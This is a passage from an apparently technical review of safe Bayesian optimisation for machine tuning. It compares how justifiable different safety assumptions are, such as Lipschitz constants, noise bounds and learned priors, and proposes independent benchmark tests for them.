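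| Lipschitz constant L with noise bound E | physics, sensitivity analysis, repeated readings at a safe setting | two readings that differ by more than L times their distance plus 2E | the method may certify an unsafe setting, most likely near a steep drop |

For a single new machine with a few parameters, L and the noise bound E seem the easiest to justify, because an engineer can trace each to something physical. E is the stronger of the two, since L is harder to justify near a stability limit. A decay rate is easier to justify for an existing control law that a computer can evaluate anywhere, and a learned prior is easiest to justify for a large fleet of similar machines. A directly guessed norm bound is the hardest to justify, because it is the hardest to connect to anything outside the mathematics.

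### Tests on functions that no method generated

Most of the evidence so far comes from functions that suit the method under test, such as random sums of its own kernel. Tokmak and colleagues also used six simulated control tasks that were more independent of their method, but for these they recorded whether the experiments were safe, not whether the error band contained the score function.

A fairer comparison would use machines that are cheap enough to break, or detailed simulators not built from kernels. Engineers would first measure each score function on a dense grid, including the unsafe settings and the region around any stability limit. They would fix each method's assumptions in advance and give it only the readings that a safe search could collect. The main results would be the share of machines on which a method tests an unsafe setting, and how much it improves the other machines.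 Showing with 95% confidence that a method fails on fewer than 1% of machines would require 299 machines without a failure, but a few dozen would be enough to expose an assumption that fails on one machine in five.

The claim that users can judge a Lipschitz constant L also needs testing. Engineers could estimate L, the noise bound and the range of the score from a description of the machine, before anyone measures it. Comparing their estimates with the dense measurements would show how often L is too small and how large a margin it needs. If a margin large enough for most machines also stops the search, the practical case for using L is much weaker.

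For learned priors, the test tasks should differ in a known way from the tasks used to learn the prior. On the linear axis, for example, one could learn the prior from movements of up to 1 millimetre and test it on movements of 10 millimetres. If the intervals widened enough to stay valid, this would be better evidence for the fallback to a plain Gaussian process than results on more tasks from the same range.
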